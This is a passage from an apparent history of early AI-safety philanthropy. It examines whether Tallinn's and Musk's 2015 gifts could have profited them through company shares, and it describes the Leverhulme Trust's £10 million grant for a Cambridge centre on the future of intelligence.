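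In 2015 nobody could be sure whether warnings of extinction would raise or lower the value of the donors' holdings. The usual reply to the critics is that such warnings could lower it by frightening customers or inviting regulation. This is plausible, but AI companies have since grown enormously while their leaders issued warnings.

A stronger reply is that the donors' stakes were too small to make their gifts a sensible way to profit. A donor pays for the whole gift but receives only a small share of any rise in a company's value. Someone who owns 1% of a company and gives away $10 million needs its value to rise by $1 billion to break even, which is more than Google paid for all of DeepMind. FLI spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, mostly on the Puerto Rico meeting, which Tallinn paid for. Even if he had still held his 1% of DeepMind, its value would have had to rise by about $14.5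 million to repay that full amount. Buying more shares would have been a much simpler way to profit from AI.

This makes profit from existing shares an unlikely motive for the gifts, but the donors may still have influenced which questions researchers asked. It is also a weaker defence of Musk after mid-2015, when he was planning a laboratory that would compete with Google for researchers and attention, because a reputation for taking safety seriously could help attract both.

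Some of the money came from outside the technology industry. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity whose wealth comes from the soap business that became part of Unilever, announced £10 million, more than Musk's gift, for a new centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence. CSER, which Tallinn had helped to found and fund, developed the proposal, so his early money may have helped to attract the grant. But the trust, which had no AI company to promote, judged the subject worth ten years of support.
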